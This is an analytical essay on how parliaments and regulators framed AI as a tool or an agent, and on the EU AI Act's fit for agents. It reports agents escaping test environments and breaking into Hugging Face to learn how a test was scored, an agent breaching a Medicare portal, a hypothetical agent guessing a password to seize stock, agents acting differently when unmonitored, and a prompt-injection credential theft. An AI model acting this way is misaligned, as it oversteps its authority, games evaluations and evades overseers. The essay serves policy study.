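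The committee asked the government to align its definition with other countries' within eight months. Its complaint shows that cautious language about AI is not always the responsible choice. If only a machine that understands its orders counts as autonomous, a drone that picks its own targets is just a sophisticated tool, and a treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover it. The technical standard ISO/IEC 22989 has a similarly strict definition, but a standards committee has less to gain from strictness than a ministry that opposes a ban.

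The peers ended with five principles for a code of conduct. The fifth is that nobody should vest in AI "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This fits badly with calling AI a tool, because it would be odd to warn people against giving an ordinary tool autonomous power. It fits well with holding people responsible, because people would be the ones giving AI that power. The word "deceive" also makes the principle hard to apply to Sarah, the bank's software, which sounds human enough to fool a customer. The software may be deceiving the customer, or the bank may be doing so through the software. The principle condemns only the first, and the committee treated the episode as a minor oddity.

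The committee wanted companies to sign up to the code voluntarily, with no statutory basis "at least initially", and considered AI-specific regulation inappropriate at that stage.

### What members say in debates

A committee chooses its words over months, so its report may not reflect how legislators usually talk. Reimagine ADM's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis*, a blog post from a University of Helsinki project on automated decision-making, covers far more speakers. Ajda Pretnar Žagar, a researcher at the University of Ljubljana, collected 1,025 speeches from the British Parliament that mention AI, dating from 2015 to July 2022. More than 250 are from 2018, the year of the Lords report. Pretnar Žagar then added 501 speeches from 40 sessions between December 2022 and April 2024, kept only the sentences that mention AI, and used software to group sentences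 with similar vocabulary.

The earlier speeches fell into groups on healthcare, data protection, Brexit and industry. Adding the later speeches produced a new group, made up mostly of recent speeches, on the risks of AI. Pretnar Žagar concludes that members first used AI as a rhetorical device, then saw it as "a useful automation tool (as in early 2020)", and now consider it so embedded in society that they have started to address its risks. The timing fits the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023.

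This is weaker evidence of a move away from "tool" than it looks. The phrase "useful automation tool" is the researcher's summary, and the post doesn't report how often members said "tool" or "agent". The two batches of speeches also differ. The first includes any speech that mentions AI, while the second includes only debates with AI in the title, which are likely to say more about risks in any year. The choice of speeches could therefore explain part of the change. Talk of risk also doesn't imply that members see AI as an agent, since tools can be dangerous too. Pretnar Žagar calls the results "partial and open-ended", and the speeches stop before most official writing on agents began.

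A Lords debate of 5 June 2026 (Hansard, *House of Lords*, 2026) suggests that members added the newer vocabulary of agents to the older vocabulary of tools. The Archbishop of Canterbury, who opened the debate, expected more young people to be out of work as "agentic AI starts to come online". In the same speech, the Archbishop called AI "the perfect tool" for anyone who wants to create fake news and said it might be "an extraordinary tool" for building a more just world.

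Lord Knight of Weymouth, a Labour peer, described AI as a collaborator, a threat and a tool within about five minutes. He said he had two collaborators called Claude, his wife and Anthropic's AI model, and that the model had helped with the speech. He then warned of superintelligent systems that "could act autonomously from human control" and threaten the human species, and soon afterwards asked Parliament to make it easier to be "pro-social with these tools". These views can be consistent, because somebody can find today's chatbot handy for summarising philosophers and still fear what a later system might do. But one quotation from a debate is a poor guide to how a legislator thinks about AI. Lord Waldegrave, a Conservative who spoke next, was worried about machines designing more intelligent machines "without our intervention and our control". Both he and Knight called for regulation.

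### A question about the AI Act

The wording had legal consequences in the European Parliament because the EU had a statute to interpret by 2025, the AI Act. Members can put written questions to the European Commission, and its answers show how it reads the law. In 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, gave "preliminary observations" on how the Act applies to agents. *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that her observations raised doubts about whether an agent always counts as an AI system. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who had worked on the Act in Parliament, asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the definition might not cover the actions that agents take autonomously. The Commission planned to monitor developments and did not rule out doing more.

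Lagodinsky had some basis for this, since the AI Act doesn't list actions among an AI system's outputs. When the Lisbon agent pays for a hotel room, it does more than produce a prediction, content or a recommendation. But the list also includes "decisions", which describes the payment well enough, and the words "such as" leave room for other outputs. A court would be unlikely to excuse a company on the grounds that its software takes actions and so isn't an AI system.

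The warning is a stronger objection to the rules on high-risk systems, because an agent can take on a use that its provider never intended. The Commission has since addressed both points by interpreting the existing law, in its help desk's answer on agents and its draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Neither point required a new definition, which may be why the Commission chose not to reopen a law that had taken three years to negotiate.

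### Two British committees in autumn 2026

By 2026 several committees at Westminster wanted legislation, and two of them published detailed proposals within ten weeks of each other. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published the first, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), on 14 September. The Joint Committee's special adviser, Yeung, had told the Lords committee in 2017 that ideas about liability hadn't yet adapted to AI.

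The committee, which has members from both houses, writes mainly about systems that organisations use on people. It heard of software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, or recognises faces in public places without consent. It also heard of people using AI to make sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. In all these cases people use AI to act on other people, so the tool framing fits. The committee concentrates on the rights to equality, privacy and an effective remedy. A remedy is harder to get because people often don't know that AI played a part in a decision about them, and couldn't find out how it reached its result if they did.

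The committee briefly describes agents as "small, specialised pieces of software" that make decisions and operate alone or together to achieve "pre-specified objectives". It reserves "agentic AI" for several agents working as one system, as the OECD generally does. "Small, specialised" may suit an agent that handles one subtask in a larger system, but it poorly describes the agents that most worried other legislators in 2026, which ran on some of the largest general-purpose models in existence. "Pre-specified" implies that the objectives come from outside the agent, much as "human-defined" did in the OECD's definition until 2023.

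The committee's main complaint is that British law applies mostly when somebody deploys a system, and that powerful developers pass liability on to customers who have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. The committee would give everyone in the supply chain a duty of due diligence, scaled to their role and the seriousness of the risk. A single new regulator would enforce the rules, and high-risk systems would need approval before anyone supplied or used them. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee adds that having a "human in the loop" doesn't by itself amount to meaningful human involvement.

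Low-risk systems would face lighter rules. Rijo reports that the committee's examples are planning social events, shopping and simple administrative tasks. An agent that books weekend trips would presumably count as low-risk, even if it had a payment card and acted while its user was asleep. Sorting systems by use makes sense when the concern is discrimination, but it can fail to account for how much a system can do unsupervised.

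However, the committee also made a recommendation that goes far beyond regulating use. Rijo quotes its call to prohibit "the development and provision of very powerful AI systems", such as superintelligence, that risk widespread and very serious harm, including a "capacity to evade effective human control". A ban on development would apply before a system had any users, and the recommendation treats AI as an agent, since only something that acts can evade control. Although the report is mostly about tools, this proposal is more drastic than anything in the guidance on agents from Singapore or the EU. The committee gave it little publicity, and its announcement lists subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling and biometric data as possible subjects for bans, but not superintelligence.

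A parliamentary committee proposed outlawing superintelligent machines, in a document otherwise about facial recognition and data protection. It left the exact list of prohibited practices to a public consultation. Eight years earlier, a Lords committee had set such machines aside to focus on more mundane risks. The proposed ban would be hard to apply, because a regulator would need to predict before training whether a model will have an ability that may only become visible afterwards.

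The second set of proposals, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November. The committee had opened its inquiry only on 13 October, when it questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The human rights committee had started in July 2025, and noted that there had been many high-profile developments since it finished taking evidence. The two reports may differ as much because of this timing as because of the committees' different remits.

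The business committee writes that AI agents "have broken out of test environments", accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. It also states that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, "differs from conventional tools", because it "can serve many purposes" instead of performing one specific task. The committee does not give the agents' escapes as a reason for this distinction. Serving many purposes does not make something an agent, since a laptop does so too. The phrase "conventional tools" also leaves open the possibility that frontier AI is an unconventional tool.

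| | Human rights committee | Business committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main harms | Discrimination, loss of privacy, lack of remedy | Misuse, cyber-attacks, loss of control |
| Who would have duties | Everyone in the supply chain, according to role and risk | Mainly the developers of frontier models |
| Before release | Due diligence, and approval for high-risk systems | Government access to models, independent checks, evidence of safety, containment |
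| After release | Disclosure to the people affected, and a regulator able to take systems off the market | Compulsory incident reports, and a power to restrict or halt deployment |
| Prohibitions | Certain uses, and very powerful AI that risks very serious harm | Criminal offences for people who misuse models |

The business committee's own proposals come from a list of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The government has not defined which harms and risks are acceptable. It has no statutory right to examine models and no independent way to verify what companies say about safety. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release or report incidents afterwards, and no authority has adequate powers to stop a deployment. The committee also found weak protection for whistleblowers, inadequate means of redress, and too few safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download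 and the developer can't recall.

Most of this would be familiar to a company that makes medicines or aircraft, and would make sense for any dangerous product. The remaining gap is harder to explain by generality or ordinary product safety. The committee wants controls on how companies train models and use them internally, with containment that an authority can enforce. Such controls are needed only if a product can do harm before anyone has bought it. They don't quite require the agent framing, because laboratories contain viruses without attributing goals to them. But a virus doesn't look for flaws in its container, so agents that bypass safeguards are a reason to design containment differently.

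The committee thinks no single approach will be enough and suggests combining five: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety, which Britain could pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The criminal penalties follow from regarding a model as a tool. Both committees also object that developers' cooperation with the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, is only voluntary.

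Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, raised the subject with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November (transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne said that companies were beginning to use AI to improve AI without humans in the loop, which created "a new risk of loss of control", meaning that people might be unable to stop or correct what the systems do. Burnham read out a letter in which the AI Security Institute said it believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

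The prime minister then offered four principles. The first was control at every level, so that AI does what people want and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene. The others were transparency about risks, verification by independent experts, and using AI for good. Explaining the last, Burnham spoke of developers "building instruments" and of keeping models in the hands of good actors. In one answer, he had described AI both as something that might escape human control and as an instrument whose effects depend on who holds it. The two ideas lead to different precautions, since restricting access keeps a model away from criminals but can't stop it from misbehaving inside the company that made it. For its announcement, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office chose the first idea and described human control over AI systems as the core principle.

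### Bills in the US Congress

American legislators can put striking language into bills more freely, because a single senator can introduce one without the support of a committee or the government. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems, and would forbid developers to deploy one without taking part. The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario", which covers a system that pursues goals its operators didn't intend or undermines their attempts to oversee it. It defines "scheming behavior" as a system deceiving the people in charge of it, for instance by hiding what it can do.

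The word "scheming" describes software as an agent about as strongly as a legal text can, since it implies an aim and a plan to conceal it. This is reasonable for the bill's purposes, because a test for deception has to describe deception, and a tester can check whether a system conceals an ability without deciding whether it has intentions in the human sense. The definition also avoids the disputed term "AI agent", so an argument about how many agents make a system agentic wouldn't affect it.

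Hawley introduced another AI bill that month with Dick Durbin, a Democrat. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue developers for a defective design or a failure to warn. Hawley's other bill describes AI as something that may scheme against its operators. The two bills are compatible, because that one covers what officials should look for before a system's release, while the AI LEAD Act covers who is liable if the system hurts someone.

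## What drove the turn to agents

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote "scheming behavior" into their bill in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. So at least some official talk of AI as an agent came before the incidents that might seem to explain it. Three other explanations are plausible: companies started selling agents that worked, officials adopted those companies' vocabulary, and researchers' warnings reached governments. All four could be partly true, but each would affect the dates and wording of official texts differently.

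The wording used by the European Parliament in 2017 and Congress in 2018 matches the textbook theory of agents and came years before anyone could buy a coding agent, so none of these explanations has to account for it. It is harder to explain the wave of official papers specifically about AI agents that began in 2025, and the more alarmed language of late 2026.

### How "agentic" spread

Researchers were using the adjective "agentic" before companies had many products to sell under that name. In February 2023 Chan, Salganik and colleagues published *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They called a system more agentic the more it works out for itself how to reach a goal, affects the world without a person in between, and plans far ahead. They stressed that a system's being agentic doesn't take responsibility away from people. A month later OpenAI cited their paper in its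 *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks, and explained that "agentic" was not meant to suggest sentience. In December Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early company guide to controlling such software.

Another source for governments was the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by about 30 countries. An interim version came out in 2024, and full reports followed in 2025 and 2026.

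| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February to March 2023 | Chan and colleagues' paper and OpenAI's system card use "agentic"; a programmer releases AutoGPT, which runs GPT-4 in a loop |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's guide to governing agentic systems |
| May 2024 | Interim *International AI Safety Report* |
| October 2024 to July 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI release agents that operate computers, browse the web and write code |
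| January 2025 | First full *International AI Safety Report* |
| July 2025 to February 2026 | Official papers on agents from New Zealand, New South Wales, the UK's ICO, Singapore, the OECD and Spain |
| February 2026 | Second *International AI Safety Report* |
| June and July 2026 | OpenAI agents breach an Australian government portal and then Hugging Face |
| July and September 2026 | The public learns of the Hugging Face attack, and two months later of the Australian breach |
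| November 2026 | California sues OpenAI, a UK committee asks for powers to halt deployments, and Australia announces a regulator |

The official papers on agents came before the incidents, so the incidents cannot be why officials began using the term. The Australian breach also cannot have influenced what officials wrote over the summer, because OpenAI did not report it until September.

### Products that people could buy

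If products drove the change, official papers should appear within a year or two of them, come from authorities whose work the products affect, and deal with permissions, payments and personal data. The papers of 2025 and early 2026 fit this well. Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025. In June 2025 the ICO promised to examine agents. The ICO and Singapore's IMDA published their papers in January 2026. By then, according to PPC Land, Amazon had launched an agent for managing advertising campaigns and PubMatic was running live campaigns with its own.

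It seems likely that officials turned to agents in 2025 because models had become good enough to sell as agents, which gave officials products to write guidance about. Rising capability alone doesn't explain the timing, because it had been rising steadily for years. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the length of software tasks the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

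The most striking figure on the spread of agents in the OECD's February 2026 paper is that the number of projects using agent frameworks on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, grew by 920 percent between early 2023 and mid-2025. The figure is weak evidence because the starting number was tiny; two of the frameworks, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, only came out in spring 2023. It also comes from SuperAGI, a company that makes agent software.

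A survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is better evidence. It had more than 49,000 responses from 177 countries. PPC Land reports that about half of the respondents were using agents at work or planned to, 38 percent had no such plans, and the rest used AI only to suggest or complete code. That half includes people who only planned to use agents, and programmers took up agents earlier than most people. More than 80 percent were worried about data security and privacy when using agents, and slightly more were worried about accuracy. The OECD also warns against confusing adoption with maturity. Still, the survey shows that many programmers were at least considering agents before most regulators wrote about them.

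### Whose vocabulary it was

If officials borrowed their words from industry, their documents should repeat phrases that companies had used earlier, including vague ones. Osmond and Jego's survey contains one example, a European Commission report that describes agents in the same phrases as Google Cloud. Singapore's framework may be another. IMDA's term for the range of things an agent may do, "action-space", also appears in OpenAI's December 2023 guide. Both documents recommend limiting this range, requiring approval for some actions, monitoring agents automatically, making each agent traceable to someone and keeping the ability to switch it off.

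But the shared wording doesn't prove borrowing, though it is consistent with it. "Action space" is a much older term from reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, and IMDA's drafters could have found it there. Two groups might also settle on the same precautions independently.

The OECD's paper looks more academic than commercial. It compares 18 sources and finds that all of them mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data or inputs. According to PPC Land, more than 190 experts attended a workshop on the paper in November 2025, and the contributors included Stuart Russell and IBM's Francesca Rossi. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which marketing often conflates. A thermostat has autonomy, the capacity to act without direct human involvement, but it lacks agency, which also involves forming goals independently, reasoning over the long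 term and adapting a strategy.

This is very different from the OECD's 2019 definition, in which humans supplied the objectives. But the paper's scale of autonomy, like IMDA's, measures how much is left for people to do. It runs from systems that only make recommendations to systems that act with no human involvement.

By mid-2026, public bodies could take their definitions from one another. In one paper, the French public research institute Inria (2026) cites academic surveys and the OECD for its account of agentic AI. Inria then asks how agentic AI differs from "other tools", so it uses the new term but still describes AI as a tool.

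Industry's influence probably explains why so many officials chose "agentic" when their definitions already used "autonomous". It explains much less about why they wrote about agents at all. This explanation is also hard to test separately from the first, because companies usually launch a new kind of product and its name together.

### Warnings from researchers

AI safety researchers use the words "scheming", "misaligned" and "loss of control", but companies rarely use them to advertise their agents, so finding them in official documents is fairly good evidence that the researchers' warnings had an effect. If this explanation is right, the words should appear before any serious incident and often describe what AI might do in future.

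The OECD's explanatory memorandum mentioned misalignment in March 2024. That September, a Chinese standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which warns that AI may one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. Few Western official texts at the time described AI as an agent in such strong terms. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their AI bill the same month.

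The way expert reports described agents changed between 2024 and 2026. The interim *International AI Safety Report* of May 2024 treated agents mainly as something developers were trying to build. The January 2025 report defined them as general-purpose AI that can make plans, carry out tasks with several steps and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. By February 2026 the experts were describing agents as a present problem. They wrote that agents carry greater risks because they act by themselves, which gives people less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

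Warnings explain the guidance on agents less well. IMDA considers the risks of agents familiar, and the ICO is mostly concerned with personal information. Fear of scheming machines does not seem to have prompted either paper. The warnings were also much older than the official texts that echo them, and the Lords committee of 2018 had set such worries aside. Politicians must have become more receptive after that, probably because AI had become visibly more capable. They may have used the language of the warnings to express a concern that came from the products.

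### The break-in at Hugging Face

If incidents changed official language, the change should come after July 2026, begin with the governments most affected, and concern containment, reporting and the power to stop a system.

The Hugging Face attack began during a test of AI agents' cybersecurity skills at OpenAI. Two researchers from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating it. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated without permission, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how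 the test was scored.

METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies. After the attack, it called on those companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including the "motives" behind the behaviour (METR's quotation marks). Investigators can hardly pursue that question without describing the programs as agents, since "someone misused it" doesn't explain why 700 of them joined in.

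The federal response was slow. The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). In August, *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the think tank CSIS, argued that the attack had exposed deep flaws in AI regulation as well as in the laboratories' security. OpenAI blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security, according to Otto (2026, *OpenAI*). But on 22 September, after several more disclosures of hacking by agents, President Trump was still defending a hands-off policy, citing competition with China (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*).

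In early October, American lawmakers and lawyers were still debating which law could hold a company liable for its agents' hacks. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) lists the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law on hacking), the powers of the Federal Trade Commission, and new legislation as candidates. State officials moved sooner: a coalition of attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI in August, and California sued in November. The same incident led states to act while the president argued for restraint, so an incident is not enough by itself to change policy.

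### Australia before and after

Australia is a better test because its government stated its position shortly before an incident and again shortly after. In April 2026, replying to a Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) said that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI. On 10 November it announced a dedicated AI safety regulator.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending gained access to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It told the responsible agency on 10 September, by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and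 the news reached the prime minister's office nine days later.

When Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September, he called the AI an agent, saying that "an artificial intelligence agent has infiltrated an Australian government website" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). No personal information was thought to have leaked. He described the breach again in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Within a week, his government had told departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026).

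The plans of 10 November went much further. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could fine companies that break safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to tell the government quickly about cybersecurity incidents. The planned standards would also require companies to report "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with their intentions, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The laws are due in 2027.

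The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, commissioned because of the Medicare breach, had recommended considering compulsory reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". California's 2025 law, by comparison, makes loss of control over a model reportable if it causes death or injury. The Medicare breach injured nobody, and Albanese himself called its direct effects minor. A government that had just learned of such behaviour three months late could be expected to want a duty to report it before anyone gets hurt.

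Much of the plan, however, responds to OpenAI's delay in informing the government more than to the agent's conduct. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long". A duty to notify quickly would address that complaint just as well if an employee had broken into the portal by hand. The review also suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model "engages in harmful conduct" that the company didn't take reasonable steps to stop. Much as in California's complaint against OpenAI, this wording describes the model as doing the harm, although it is the company that commits the crime.

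Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, described AI as both a tool and an agent in consecutive sentences. He told reporters that nobody should be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded", which compares AI to a gun. He then called for criminal law to catch up with "how this new technology is able to act".

In June, before either incident was public, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia and its Five Eyes intelligence partners had warned about AI mainly as something attackers use. They also thought it was useful for defence, a "vital tool" in Cyber Daily's wording. By November, Australian officials were planning for incidents that could occur without an attacker's orders.

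The breach doesn't fully explain this. The government was already escalating its rhetoric on AI before it happened, according to The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026), and Information Age describes the incident as giving ministers "more fuel" for legislation. The timing doesn't show whether the breach changed the government's mind or gave it an occasion for regulation it may have already wanted.

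It also cannot separate the four explanations, because the same improvement in models lies behind the products, the researchers' warnings and the break-ins. Publication dates can mislead too. The OECD finished its February 2026 paper in 2025, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights stopped taking evidence well before its report appeared in September.

Documents that name an incident are better evidence of its influence than dates are. Australia's review and California's complaint both name one, and the British business committee refers to agents breaking out of test environments. It is reasonable to think that the incidents hastened the demands for containment, compulsory reporting and powers to halt a deployment, and made them stricter. But the 2025 bill and the California law had already included versions of some of these demands before the incidents.

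### China and the United States

Official warnings in China also grew stronger. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published in November 2026 by Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay has no legal force, but the journal signals to officials what the party considers acceptable to say. The word "already" is the main departure from China's 2024 framework, which placed the danger in the future. The break-ins of summer 2026 could explain the change, although the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

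The statements that followed the meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month are weaker evidence of a change. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Chinese ethical norms for AI had used nearly the same words in 2021. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, did not find this in any written statement from the talks. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the agreement Bessent described would extend an older commitment.

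The phrase "human control" also fits either framing, since a commander controls a weapon as a tool and a laboratory tries to control an agent that may resist. A more specific sign of change came after an earlier summit in September. Washington then announced regular talks with Beijing on AI and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Trump was defending his hands-off policy at home that same month.

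## Which risks each framing let regulators address

After OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, Australia began planning new laws and California sued under existing ones. The EU already had the AI Act, which is the best example of what each framing lets a regulator do. Most of the Act treats AI as a product that one company sells for a purpose and another uses, which fits the tool framing. Its rules for the most capable general-purpose models are closer to the agent framing, because they treat a model's autonomy as relevant in itself.

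Suppose a furniture maker in Ghent subscribes to a general-purpose AI agent, which a software company in Dublin built on an American developer's language model. An employee tells the agent to order 2,000 brass hinges at the lowest price, for delivery by Friday. The cheapest supplier's website lists none in stock until Monday. Although nobody has hijacked the agent or told it to break in, it guesses a staff password, logs in to the supplier's internal stock system, finds a batch reserved for another customer, and reassigns it to the furniture maker, which receives the hinges on Friday.

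In September 2026 Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model had guessed credentials that it believed the test allowed it to use.

### Classification by purpose

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, which include education, employment and policing. This approach assumes that the danger comes from what people use a system for. That is true of a CV filter, which, if biased, can shut thousands of people out of jobs while working just as its buyer intended.

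*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide, sorts agents into nine types according to what they do. None of the types covers buying hinges. The closest is an accounting agent that checks invoices and triggers payments, and it becomes high-risk only if it also assesses whether someone is creditworthy, regardless of whether it might guess a password.

The hinge agent could still be high-risk because of its stated uses, which don't affect its ability to break in by guessing passwords. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the software company takes on the full set of duties if it advertises the agent for any office task, including screening job applicants, and avoids them if it consistently excludes such uses.

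### Provider and deployer

The Act's division of duties between providers and deployers works well if the provider determines how a system behaves and the deployer determines what it is for. With an agent, the deployer does some of both. The furniture maker, as the deployer, decided which websites the agent could visit and how much it could spend, but set no rule about passwords.

In the law article *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) worry that deployers have such light duties when they may have the most control over a running agent. Even for a high-risk system, the only deployer duties they consider relevant to performance are monitoring and keeping logs. The American developer knows the model best but can't foresee every combination of tools that customers will give it. The software company depends on the developer for information, and the Act gives it few ways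 to demand more than a general account of the model's limitations.

A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An amendment adopted in June 2026 requires the original provider to share documentation and known ways the system fails with that company, and to give it access for testing, unless the original provider has clearly stated that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk uses. None of this would affect the hinge order, because the furniture maker never changed the agent's purpose.

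The supplier is neither a provider nor a deployer. It can complain to an authority, but liability law determines whether anyone must compensate it.

### Assessment before sale

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that it is accurate, robust and secure, and that it performs consistently. In most of the sensitive areas, the provider assesses this itself. Gardhouse and colleagues think the approach suits systems with a settled task, such as recognising images, because a tester can compare the answers with correct ones. Many agents have tasks with no correct answer. For example, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities.

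The hinge agent's task, by contrast, had a correct answer. It found the right hinges at the lowest price by Friday, so it would pass a test of accuracy. The robustness requirement comes closer to covering its behaviour, since a high-risk system must cope with errors and faults in its surroundings. But the Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, and an agent that gets past every obstacle is in a sense too robust. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the requirement largely leaves out agents that pursue a goal by unintended means.

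The Act also requires providers to manage a high-risk system's risks throughout its life. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this duty limited because it covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving technical information. That seems too pessimistic for the hinge agent, since providers know that agents guess passwords, and they can design against it. Nannini and colleagues stress limiting an agent's privileges outside the language model. The surrounding software could then refuse any login with a password that the agent was not issued.

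Gardhouse and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations whose pricing algorithms learned to collude, which raised margins at drivers' expense. Testing each algorithm separately might not have revealed the collusion.

An agent also keeps collecting information after the assessment. In 2025 a startup's agent told an outsider about a possible acquisition, then sent an apology that nobody had approved. The Act's data rules for high-risk systems mainly cover the data providers use for training and testing, so they would do little to prevent such incidents.

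The Act deals better with sabotage. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who exploit a weakness to change what the system does. In one attack of this kind, hidden instructions on a website led Google's coding agent Antigravity to steal a user's credentials and code. The requirement fits easily with the tool framing because the threat comes from a person tampering with someone else's equipment.

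### Human oversight

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, supervise, override and stop them, and it requires deployers to assign competent people to do this. It also warns of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. These rules suit a system that makes one recommendation at a time, because a person can review each one. A recruiter, for example, can read a CV that the system rejected and disagree.

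An employee at the furniture maker, who must approve every payment above 500 euros, sees an order for hinges at a good price and approves it. The login several steps earlier didn't need approval because it wasn't a payment. To catch it, someone would have had to follow the agent's log as it worked, and the company would then have saved little by using an agent. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

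Agents may also follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they don't, according to research cited by Gardhouse and colleagues. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may produce systems that evade oversight. The Act's article on oversight doesn't mention this possibility, but a court could still hold that people can't effectively oversee a system that misleads them.

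### Duties on the most capable models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk depend on what a model can do rather than on its intended purpose. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply. Its signatories promise to assess at least four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. They must test a model on open-ended tasks, with the kinds of tools customers might attach to it. They must also consider whether it could collude with other AI systems or copy itself out of the developer's control.

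These rules had the best chance of preventing the hinge break-in. If the developer had tested its model on long purchasing tasks in which some goods were out of stock, it might have found that the model guessed passwords. It could then have retrained the model or delayed its release.

Such tests are feasible but can mislead. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in an office, where it sold metal cubes below cost. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

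A systemic risk must also be able to spread widely and have a significant effect on the EU market or on society. One break-in at a hinge supplier doesn't qualify, but a model's tendency to break in could if it were repeated across millions of customers. The rules give the developer a reason to look for that tendency, but they don't help this supplier. They also apply only to the most capable models, even though a weaker model with a browser could guess a simple password.

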